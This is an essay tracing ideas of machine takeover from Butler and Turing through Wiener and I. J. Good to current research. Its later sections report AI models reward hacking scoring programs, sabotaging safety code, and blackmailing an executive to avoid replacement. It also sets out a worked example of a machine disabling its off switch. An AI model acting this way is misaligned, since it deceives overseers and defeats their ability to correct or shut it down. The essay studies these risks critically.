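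In Butler's story, people feed the machines, repair them and breed better ones, because each improvement benefits its owner. Eventually people cannot live without the machines and spend their lives tending them. Control passes to the machines gradually, through many separate decisions that each seemed sensible, so the story does not depend on machines rebelling or wanting anything.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek imagined a violent machine takeover in his play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, which introduced the word "robot". In the play, mass-produced artificial workers realise they are superior to their makers and decide to kill them (Taipei Times, 2023). Čapek saw the play as a modern form of the golem legend, the old Jewish story of an artificial servant.

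Science fiction writers of the 1940s looked for ways to prevent machines from taking control. In 1942 Isaac Asimov set out three laws for his fictional robots, the first of which forbids them to harm people. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots devoted to protecting people from harm do so by taking away their freedom.

Anyone writing about electronic brains in the late 1940s therefore had two existing stories of how machines might take over. In one, people slowly become dependent on machines, and in the other, the machines revolt. The newspaper phrase about a monster in control could fit either story. The two require different precautions, because armed guards and off switches might stop a revolt but would do little about a machine that people depended on too much to turn off.

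### Turing's two talks of 1951

Turing made his plainest statements about machines taking over just after the 1940s, in two talks that later writers often treat as one.

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, about 1951) is mostly about how to educate a machine. The teacher would again use reward and punishment. The machine would index its past experiences, look up situations similar to the current one, and choose based on how those had turned out. Turing also wanted to give each machine a tape of random figures to influence its choices, so that its education would not completely determine its behaviour.

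Near the end, Turing asked his audience to suppose that such machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

Turing argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, so they would not lose what they had learnt, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", as Butler had described in *Erewhon*.

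Turing's "therefore" leaves out a large step in the argument. He gave reasons for thinking that machines would become cleverer than people, but being cleverer does not by itself put machines in control. Ministers command advisers who know far more than they do, and a company's owner may employ engineers more skilled than he is. Turing needed a further reason why people would lose that kind of authority over machines.

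Turing's reference to *Erewhon* may indicate how he thought machines would take control. If he had Butler's gradual process in mind, people would hand over more and more decisions because the machines made better ones, until people could no longer take back control. But Turing did not spell this out or say what goals the machines would have, although he had just described how a teacher would shape their likes and dislikes.

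The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), aired on BBC radio on 15 May and again on 3 July. It was part of a series of five talks on the new computers. Jones's *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (2004) lists the other speakers as Hartree, Newman, Wilkes and the engineer Freddie Williams. Copeland says Turing missed the first broadcast but found the courage to listen to the repeat.

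Turing spent most of this talk on the description of digital computers as brains, which had started the quarrel in 1946. He thought it not altogether unreasonable, because a suitable program could in principle make a computer behave like a brain. He said the wisest objection was that nobody yet knew how to write the program, and he fully agreed with it. He compared the task to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island with too little paper. He thought the machine would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, unless engineers found better ways of storing information.

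After the rational arguments, he turned to what he called the irrational ones. Many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they did not like it, he said, and he could see why: "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do." He added that even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

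Turing compared the danger from machines with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day supersede people. He said hardly anyone disputed that this could happen in theory, but people didn't worry about it because pigs and rats had lived alongside them for so long without becoming much more intelligent. People felt that if it happened at all, it would take several million years. Turing thought the danger from machines was much closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote", and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

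The two talks make different claims. In *A Heretical Theory*, Turing describes machines taking control but gives no date. In the radio talk, he gives a very loose date, but the danger he describes is that machines will surpass people in intelligence, and he allows that people might stay in charge. Proudfoot's essay joins the remark about the millennium to the line about taking control with the words "And then, he said". This suggests a dated forecast of a takeover, which Turing never made.

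### Whether he meant it

Both talks contain jokes, and scholars have drawn very different conclusions from them. The Oxford University Press post presents Turing as a calm satirist who mocked utopian predictions with his machine that appreciates sonnets, and dystopian ones with his machines that never die. The post treats his citation of *Erewhon*, a satire, as a sign of irony, and concludes that today's prophets of doom resemble the people he was laughing at.

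The post treats the reference to *Erewhon* as a sign that the comparison with pigs and rats is ironic, but the two come from different talks. Even if they came from the same talk, the reference could not settle what Turing meant, because the target of Butler's satire is disputed. Proudfoot takes Butler to be ridiculing the opponents of machinery, while Gonçalves calls the chapters on machines a satire of Darwin's theory of evolution. Butler denied in the preface to his second edition that he had meant to make Darwin look absurd.

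The post also shortens the most important quotation. It reports that Turing called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote", but omits his qualification that it was not astronomically remote and his remark about anxiety. The full passage is much less reassuring. Proudfoot's 2015 essay keeps the qualification. She too describes Turing's attitude as "gentle mockery", but she finds it partly serious and thinks he almost seemed to welcome a humbling lesson for humanity.

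In his 2004 introduction to *A Heretical Theory*, Copeland called Turing's vision of the future hackneyed and "comic-strip stuff", though he credited the insight behind it. His criticism is about how the idea sounds after fifty years of films and novels, and does not show that Turing was joking in 1951.

Other writers think Turing meant what he said. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who argues that advanced AI could escape human control, quotes Turing's 1951 remarks in *Human Compatible* (2019) as an early and serious warning.

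Gonçalves takes a middle position, arguing that Turing deliberately used irony to tell people things they did not want to hear. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) restates this argument. Denis Williams, a mathematician who knew Turing at King's College, Cambridge, recalled that he often mixed joking with seriousness. Gonçalves thinks Turing's main target was the intellectuals who expected machines to replace clerks but never themselves. He also suggests Turing hoped that learning machines, which private individuals would own and educate, might spread power more evenly through society.

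The strongest support for the first part of this account is that Turing had made nearly the same argument in 1948 and again in 1950. The 1948 report lists, among the objections to intelligent machinery, an unwillingness to admit that mankind can have any rivals in intellectual power. It adds that everyone who admits the possibility agrees that it would be very disagreeable. The 1950 paper calls this the "Heads in the Sand" objection, and states it as the hope that machines cannot think, because the consequences would be too dreadful. Turing returned to the point over several years, in a technical report, a philosophy journal and a radio talk, so he probably meant it seriously.

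Gonçalves's account of the target is less convincing. It fits the 1947 lecture, which is about masters protecting their jobs, and Turing did say that intellectual people feel the objection most strongly. But in the radio talk he spoke of "we" and of the species, and the pig and the rat would supersede professors and clerks alike. Gonçalves infers the hope of spreading power from scattered hints, and Turing did not state it in either talk.

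The best argument for reading the passage as satire is its placement. Turing put his remarks about danger under the heading of irrational arguments, which might suggest that he thought the fear irrational. But he was criticising the argument that something cannot happen because it would be unpleasant, which is bad reasoning even if the danger is real. He himself said that he could see many unpleasant features in the idea, listed them, and ended by saying that the danger can give people anxiety.

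His next remarks also suggest that he was not trying to laugh the audience out of its fears. He observed that speakers on this subject usually offered a grain of comfort by naming some human characteristic that no machine could ever imitate, then said, "I cannot offer any such comfort".

Yet Turing proposed no precautions in either talk and did not suggest that anyone should slow down. He ended the broadcast by saying that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they themselves think. Judging by the two talks, he believed that machines might well surpass people and that it was reasonable to worry about this. He also allowed that it could take up to a thousand years, and he continued to encourage people to build the machines.

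## Machines that pursue the wrong aim

In his 1947 lecture, Turing described how a computer with no hostile aim could still cause trouble. It interprets whatever people tell it in a quite definite way, he said, and has no sense of humour or proportion. Unless people say exactly what they mean, "trouble is bound to result". In his 1951 talks, he did not say what a machine in control would aim at.

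Turing was giving advice about programming, not forecasting a disaster. He recommended exact languages, such as those of symbolic logic. He also wanted programs to regularly compare figures that should agree and stop the machine if they differed. Such checks can catch a machine's errors, but they don't help when the machine correctly carries out an instruction that was itself a mistake.

Researchers now use "misalignment" to mean a system's pursuit of aims other than those its makers or users intended. Popular accounts often confuse this with rebellion. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), written for readers of *Fortune*, listed both Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice in describing the old fear of man-made devices. The monster turns on its maker, whereas the apprentice's enchanted broom fetches water as he told it to and nearly drowns him because he cannot make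 it stop.

### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out the idea more fully than Turing did. Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener and his colleagues developed the science of feedback while designing an anti-aircraft gun during the war. A system with feedback measures the results of its actions and uses them to correct what it does next, as a thermostat does. Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) gave the new science its name.

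The social warnings in that book were mainly about work and power. Wiener thought that automatic machinery would make much human labour worthless and that the trade unions were unprepared for it. He called the moral position of the science's founders "not very comfortable", in a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*.

Wiener went further in *The Machine Age* (1949), an essay for *The New York Times* that was never printed. According to *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013), the Sunday editor disliked the first draft and asked for another, and then his department asked for the first one back so that it could combine the two. Wiener, who was in Mexico and had left his copy at MIT, gave up. An independent scholar found the essay in the MIT archives in December 2012, so it can't have influenced the public argument of the 1940s.

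The essay predicts factories with almost no employees, in which computers read gauges, work valves and motors, and measure the results. Wiener then warns that machines would do what people asked, and "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrates this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The father had not thought to add that his son should live, because any human listener would have assumed it.

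Wiener saw a different problem in machines that learn. He wrote that "every degree of independence we give the machine is a degree of possible defiance". He compared such machines to a genie that would not willingly go back into its bottle, and said people had no reason to expect goodwill from them.

Wiener used both stories in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, published in 1950 and revised in 1954. In the revised edition, he compares a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the monkey's paw, because it is completely literal-minded. A machine that can learn, he writes, is like the djinnee in the bottle, and is in no way obliged to make the decisions people would have made or would accept. Researchers today similarly distinguish between giving a system the wrong objective and giving it a sound objective from which it learns something else. Pinker, who is sceptical of the danger, also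 reads the djinnee passage as an early statement of what people now call the value-alignment problem.

Yet Wiener did not expect machines to seize power. In December 1948, Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that would govern a state by predicting how its citizens would behave. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to gain control of humanity by itself, but he feared that a group of people would use it to control everyone else. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He also extended the warning to armies, corporations and government departments, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

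### Faster than people can correct

By the end of the 1950s Wiener was more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture from December 1959 that *Science* printed the following May, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In the 1954 book he had warned readers not to take Butler's *Erewhon* too seriously, but now he criticised people who dismissed Butler's prediction. He wrote that machine dominance came nearer as machines became more capable.

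His main evidence was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts) and learnt from experience. Such a program scores each possible move by adding up features of the resulting position, each multiplied by a weight:

score = (weight 1 × advantage in pieces) + (weight 2 × freedom to move) + …

The program then plays the move with the highest score. Suppose the weights are 4 for pieces and 1 for freedom, and a move wins one piece but loses three units of freedom. The move scores 4 − 3 = 1, so the program plays it rather than a quiet move that scores 0. After analyzing a record of won and lost games, the program lowers the weight for pieces to 2. The same move now scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the program plays the quiet move instead. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights but did not choose this move.

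Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat the person who wrote it. It was clumsy in the endgame because it used the same weights throughout the game. Counting pieces is a good guide until the board is nearly empty. Wiener treated this as a technical weakness, but it also shows how a measure of success that works well in familiar conditions can mislead in new ones.

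A fast enough machine can also get beyond people's control without being cleverer than they are. People may understand what it is doing only after it has finished, so they may not know when to press an off switch. If a person takes one minute to notice a mistake and stop the machine, a machine that acts a thousand times a second will already have acted 60,000 times. Wiener compared the person to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense his body's position.

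Wiener's industrial example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. In his military example, a machine built for nuclear war would have to learn from war games, because nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but sacrifice the nation. He concluded that when people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

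This warning is conditional, because the danger comes from combining a wrong purpose with actions that people cannot observe in time or cannot undo. An owner who gets a stock report from the factory every evening has a chance to correct a badly chosen target. In February 1964, a few weeks before his death, Wiener told U.S. News & World Report, in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that machines might get the upper hand. He thought the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness" about what people can safely leave to them.

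### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. In a rebuttal published in *Science* on 16 September 1960, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He added that "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. To believe otherwise, he said, is to believe in magic or to regard the human will as an illusion.

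Samuel was right that his program had no mysterious source of purpose. Everything it did followed from its instructions, its data and the games it had played. But Turing's reply to Lovelace also applies, because Samuel had not foreseen the moves that beat him.

Wiener's argument also does not depend on a machine having a will. His bottle factory has none, and it ruins its owner by doing as he ordered. Samuel's account leaves room for the same danger. A program told to win at checkers captures pieces because captures help it win, so capturing is a subsidiary intention in his sense. This is harmless in checkers, but a machine that acts in the world might use correct rules to derive, from a harmless purpose, a subsidiary aim that its programmer would have forbidden if he had thought of it.

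Samuel had not changed his mind by 1981. In draft comments on Wiener's papers, he called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that machines threaten people only as an embodiment of human stupidity and shortcomings. Samuel objected partly on moral grounds, because he thought Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings. The two men were closer on this than Samuel acknowledged, since Wiener also insisted that people could not pass responsibility for their choices to a machine. However, holding the programmer responsible for a disaster does not reduce the harm it causes.

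Later technology has further weakened Samuel's position. He chose the features his program could consider, and anyone could read its weights. Nobody chooses the features for a modern AI model this way, so it is much harder to argue that every intention it appears to have was specified in advance.

### Any aim, similar means

Writers after Wiener asked what aims a very capable machine would have. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that it would be important to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 Good added that turning off the power might not be as simple as people supposed, and that people should watch the machines' motivation. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom stated it in its usual form, as two theses, in *The Superintelligent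 Will* (2012).

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final aim, meaning an aim that a system pursues for its own sake. A chess program shows why the thesis is plausible. It looks ahead, scores each position, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search finds the moves that lose fastest. The program's ability to work out where moves lead does not determine which outcome it selects.

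The "almost" allows for aims too complicated for a simple system to represent. Some philosophers reject the thesis altogether because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and act on them. Even if such truths exist, these philosophers would still need to show that a machine that knew them would follow them, since people often know what is right and do something else.

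Orthogonality implies only that a capable machine could have a bad aim, not that it probably would. MIRI makes the much stronger claim that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. One reason to take that claim seriously is that different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The program was rewarded for getting the coin, but during training running right had always earned the reward too. They also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so wrong aims of this kind are not inevitable when developers know what to vary.

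Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence. It holds that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final aims. Suppose that a machine runs a bottle factory for 100 days, makes 1,000 bottles a day, and selects whichever plan yields the most bottles. There is a 50% chance that the manager will switch it off at the end of day 10. If the machine leaves the switch alone, its expected output is

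½ × 10,000 + ½ × 100,000 = 55,000 bottles.

If the machine could spend one day making sure that nobody can switch it off, it would then make bottles for 99 days and produce 99,000. That is 44,000 more than it would without this step, so the plan to prevent the shutdown scores higher even though the machine has no fear of death and no dislike of the manager. The margin would be the same if the machine translated 1,000 pages or examined 1,000 X-rays a day. A plan to acquire a second factory would score well for similar reasons.

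The example assumes that the machine can plan months ahead, recognises that a shutdown would affect its output, has some means of preventing it, and aims for as large a total as possible. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion does not follow. How far a system would go also matters. A machine might find a little more electricity useful but not a takeover of the grid, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* questions whether the usual arguments show that it would go that far.

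### LeCun on the drive to dominate

LeCun thinks people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people want to dominate one another because they evolved in social groups, where high rank helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve this way, they say, so they will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in. LeCun also cites orangutans, which he describes as nearly as clever as people but solitary and uninterested in domination.

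This is a good argument against the view that machines will crave power as some people do. It does not refute instrumental convergence, because the bottle machine has no drive to dominate. The machine prevents the shutdown because doing so helps it reach its goal, just as Samuel's program captures pieces because that helps it win.

LeCun gave a better answer in a public exchange with Stuart Russell and others in October 2019. Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun replied that this reason disappears as soon as the coffee arrives, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended aim without safeguards.

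His argument holds up to a point in the bottle factory example. If the order is for 5,000 bottles, the machine finishes on day 5, and a shutdown on day 10 loses no bottles. If the designer keeps the open-ended aim but subtracts the value of more than 44,000 bottles for any interference with the switch, the machine leaves the switch alone. The difficulty, as for the father with the monkey's paw, is to write a penalty that covers every form of interference, including forms the designer has not imagined. Companies also have a commercial reason to want machines that pursue broad aims, such as higher profits, for months at a time.

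Another possible safeguard is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine calculates a 60% chance that people want its next action, which is worth +1 if they do and −1 if they don't. Going ahead is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Letting a well-informed person stop the action when it is unwanted is worth 0.6 on average, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone. The advantage shrinks as the machine grows more certain, and can vanish if the person often makes mistakes. LeCun is therefore right that designers could build machines without a motive to resist, but whether they know how to do so with today's methods is a separate question.

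### Knowing what people want

Many critics think that the monkey's paw is a poor model of a superintelligent machine. Pinker has mocked the idea of a system smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to understand a simple request. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that a system would have to prove itself on smaller decisions before anyone gave it important ones, and that a system that took orders too literally would fail at the smaller ones.

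Language models have made this objection stronger, because they learn from human writing. A current chatbot will correctly answer no if asked whether someone who requests money wants his son to die, so Turing's description of a machine with no sense of proportion fits it poorly.

A system can understand what people want and still do something else. METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI models, found a clear case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of AI research tasks, each scored by a program. In 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%, the model raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring instead of doing the work. On another, larger set of tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR attributed most of the difference to the model being able to see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. METR also asked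 o3 ten times whether conduct like this respected the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

This is Wiener's nominal victory on points, except that the model had not misunderstood what was wanted. It could state the norm correctly, but training had rewarded high scores. The problem also depends heavily on circumstances, since the rate differed about fortyfold between the two sets. Narayanan and Kapoor's smaller tests would catch this sort of cheating when it is common and crude, but they would be less reliable for a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test.

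Learning from human ideas can also affect a model in unwelcome ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on real tasks that allowed such cheating. The model learnt to cheat, and at the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. A likely explanation is that the model had learnt from human writing that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too, and that the new instructions broke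 this association.

### Tests of self-preservation

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to testing instrumental convergence. Its researchers placed 16 models from several companies in a fictional firm and gave each the job of handling email and a goal to pursue. From the emails, each model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the firm's new direction also conflicted with the model's goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict of goals, the blackmail stopped.

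That comparison shows that the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the models calculated as the bottle machine does. In another version, the researchers told the models that their replacement would pursue the same goal, so staying in operation would not advance it. Most models still blackmailed the executive at a considerable rate. They may have been imitating characters in stories about threatened machines. Imitation might be easier to train away than instrumental reasoning, but the executive would be blackmailed in either case.

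Critics call experiments like this contrived, with some justification. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario left the models few other options and made the compromising facts conspicuous, and it knew of no such case in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming machines with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, used weak controls and were too quick to see human qualities in their animals. The paper calls for clearer hypotheses, proper comparison conditions and less talk of what models want.

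In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail more often when it stated that the situation was real (55% of those runs) than when it stated that it was being tested (6.5%). These statements may not reveal what governed its behaviour, but they don't support the concern that tests might exaggerate the danger because a model recognises them and plays the part the story seems to call for. The 2026 reports of models breaking out of their test environments also show that unwanted behaviour is not confined to invented stories.

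Training can reduce such behaviour considerably. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the London group Apollo Research trained models to read and reason about a set of rules before acting. The rules prohibited covert action, such as secretly withholding or distorting relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, and the smaller o4-mini's fell from 8.7% to 0.3%, though a few serious failures remained. Part of the improvement may have come from the trained models noticing more often that they were being tested. The researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert action, so the rate could be higher in ordinary use.

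Other evidence casts doubt on whether today's models pursue any aim steadily enough to fit the theory. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same problems many times and separated errors that recur from errors that vary between attempts. A system with a fixed wrong aim should go wrong in the same direction each time, but the models' errors varied more the longer they spent reasoning and acting. On some tasks, larger models were less consistent in their failures than smaller ones. If this continues, failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the study tested models of limited ability on tasks they often failed, and developers are working to make later models more reliable over long projects. A model that could stay on task for weeks would be more useful, but it would also pursue a wrong aim more persistently.

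## Machines that improve machines

A model that could stay on task for weeks could also work on the next model, which might then do the same work better. An "intelligence explosion" is rapid growth in machine ability caused by machines improving machines. In an explosion, machines could go from equaling people to far surpassing them in months, leaving little time to discover and correct a machine's wrong aim. If improvement stayed slow, people might have decades to get used to each kind of machine before the next arrived.

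### Von Neumann's machine that builds machines

In the 1940s it seemed doubtful that a machine could build even its equal. Von Neumann explained why in his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. A machine that builds another must somehow contain a complete description of it, along with equipment to read the description and do the work, so it should always be more complicated than its product. Yet living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and their complexity has increased over long stretches of evolution.

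To resolve the conflict, he imagined machines made from about a dozen kinds of simple part, floating in a reservoir that holds large numbers of each. One of these machines has three units:

- Unit A reads a set of instructions and builds whatever they describe.
- Unit B copies the instructions without acting on them.
- Unit C makes A build and then B copy, puts the copy into the new machine and sets it loose.

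Suppose someone gives the machine instructions describing A, B and C together. Unit A builds a second set of units, B copies the instructions, and C inserts the copy into the new set. The new machine can then do the same. Because B copies the instructions, they don't have to describe themselves, which would require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions. Biologists later found a similar arrangement in living cells, which read their DNA to make proteins and also copy it for the next generation.

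*AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes von Neumann's conclusion that machines need a minimum level of complication to reproduce themselves or "even construct higher entities". Machines below that level can build only simpler ones. In a lecture the next year, he said that above that level the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex and more capable than itself.

This shows that a machine can in principle build one superior to itself, but von Neumann's builder doesn't think. He pointed out that A can build something larger and more complicated only if it receives longer instructions. Evolution gets new instructions from accidental changes, most of which are useless or harmful. For machines to improve quickly, something has to write better instructions on purpose.

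Von Neumann also saw why that might be difficult. People can describe how to recognise a triangle, but nobody had managed to describe in general what it means for one thing to look like another. He suspected that the simplest description might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. A person or machine designing something that complicated might be unable to write the improvement down. Developers now avoid part of this problem by training a network instead of specifying it, but they still have to choose the network's design, data and rewards.

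Von Neumann is also the source of the word "singularity" in this debate. In 1958, after von Neumann's death, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technological progress. This progress seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Later writers used the word for the arrival of superhuman machines. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who helped popularise that meaning, acknowledged in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

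### Good's explosion

I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, proposed that the machine itself write the instructions. In December 1958 he lectured at an IBM laboratory about the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that Frank Rosenblatt hoped would recognise shapes. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that Rosenblatt had chosen a good name for it and seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

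The lecture distinguishes two levels of learning. An organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to make changes that tend to improve its procedure. Its method of making those changes is also a procedure and may itself improve, which Good called "learning of type II". Samuel's checkers program learnt only at the first level, because the rule for adjusting its weights stayed the same.

Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

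He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued research on ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. His premise has not held up well. Companies found many uses for language models that could not do a researcher's whole job, so the transition has already been longer than he feared.

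*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described the route in more detail. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby to cost many times as much, but one with that of a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than the human baby machine. People could educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

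Good also explained that by "explosive" he meant progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This is a much more modest claim than unlimited growth, because progress that fast would count as explosive even if it stopped after five years.

He considered several obstacles. A selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, but people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing. A brain beyond a certain size might have problems of organisation that it could not overcome, as some businesses and countries do, and become "mentally unbalanced". Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, although he thought the odds were against it. An editor's note after the essay added that some problems might be so hard that even an excellent artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress.

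### The argument of 1965

The best-known version of the argument is a single paragraph in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
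4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The third step is hard to dispute, because the definition already makes the machine a better designer than any person. The fourth does not follow from it, because nothing in the paragraph rules out that each improvement might be smaller or harder to find than the last. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, however many redesigns there are.

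The definition also compares the machine with individuals, whereas Turing had seen the search for new techniques as the work of a whole community. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard, describing an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole".

Good offered a reason to think the first step was within reach. In August 1962 the computer specialist B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build such a machine, Good thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

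He gave no evidence for the figure of two, and experience with language models suggests that money buys less than he assumed. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that doubling the computing power used in training reduced a model's error in predicting text by only about 3%. This counts against Good's simple arithmetic, but it does not show that ultraintelligence is out of reach, because a small reduction in this error can still bring a large gain in what the model can do.

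Good was only slightly joking when he put a value on the machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that the value could be positive or negative, since the machine might also make the human race redundant.

### Survival and docility

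People who quote Good's paragraph usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat points this out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*.

Good defended this sentence only briefly. He wrote that the machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the social problems they created as well as those due to "microbes and men". Barrat connects the sentence with the Cold War and with Good's experience of codebreaking machines that had helped to defeat Germany. Whatever Good's reasons, his claim implies that delay is dangerous too. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec also argued that a culture needs intelligent machines to protect it from deadly viruses and asteroids,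 even though the machines threaten human existence.

The other omission is the condition that the machine must be docile enough to explain how to control it. This is an odd reassurance, because people could safely accept the machine's advice only if they already knew it was trying to help them, which is what the advice was supposed to ensure. A machine with the wrong aim might have reason to recommend controls that don't work. Good took a similar approach to ethics in 1982, when he wrote that one could not rule out building the machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems.

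The circle can be broken if machines improve slowly. People could check the advice of a machine slightly more capable than themselves, use that advice to control a somewhat better machine, and continue in small steps. If the explosion is as fast as Good expected, there may be no time to check each step, and his condition is then hardest to meet.

Good later reversed his opening sentence in a short third-person biography he wrote for a computing award in 1998. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. Good wrote that the sentence dated from the Cold War and that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

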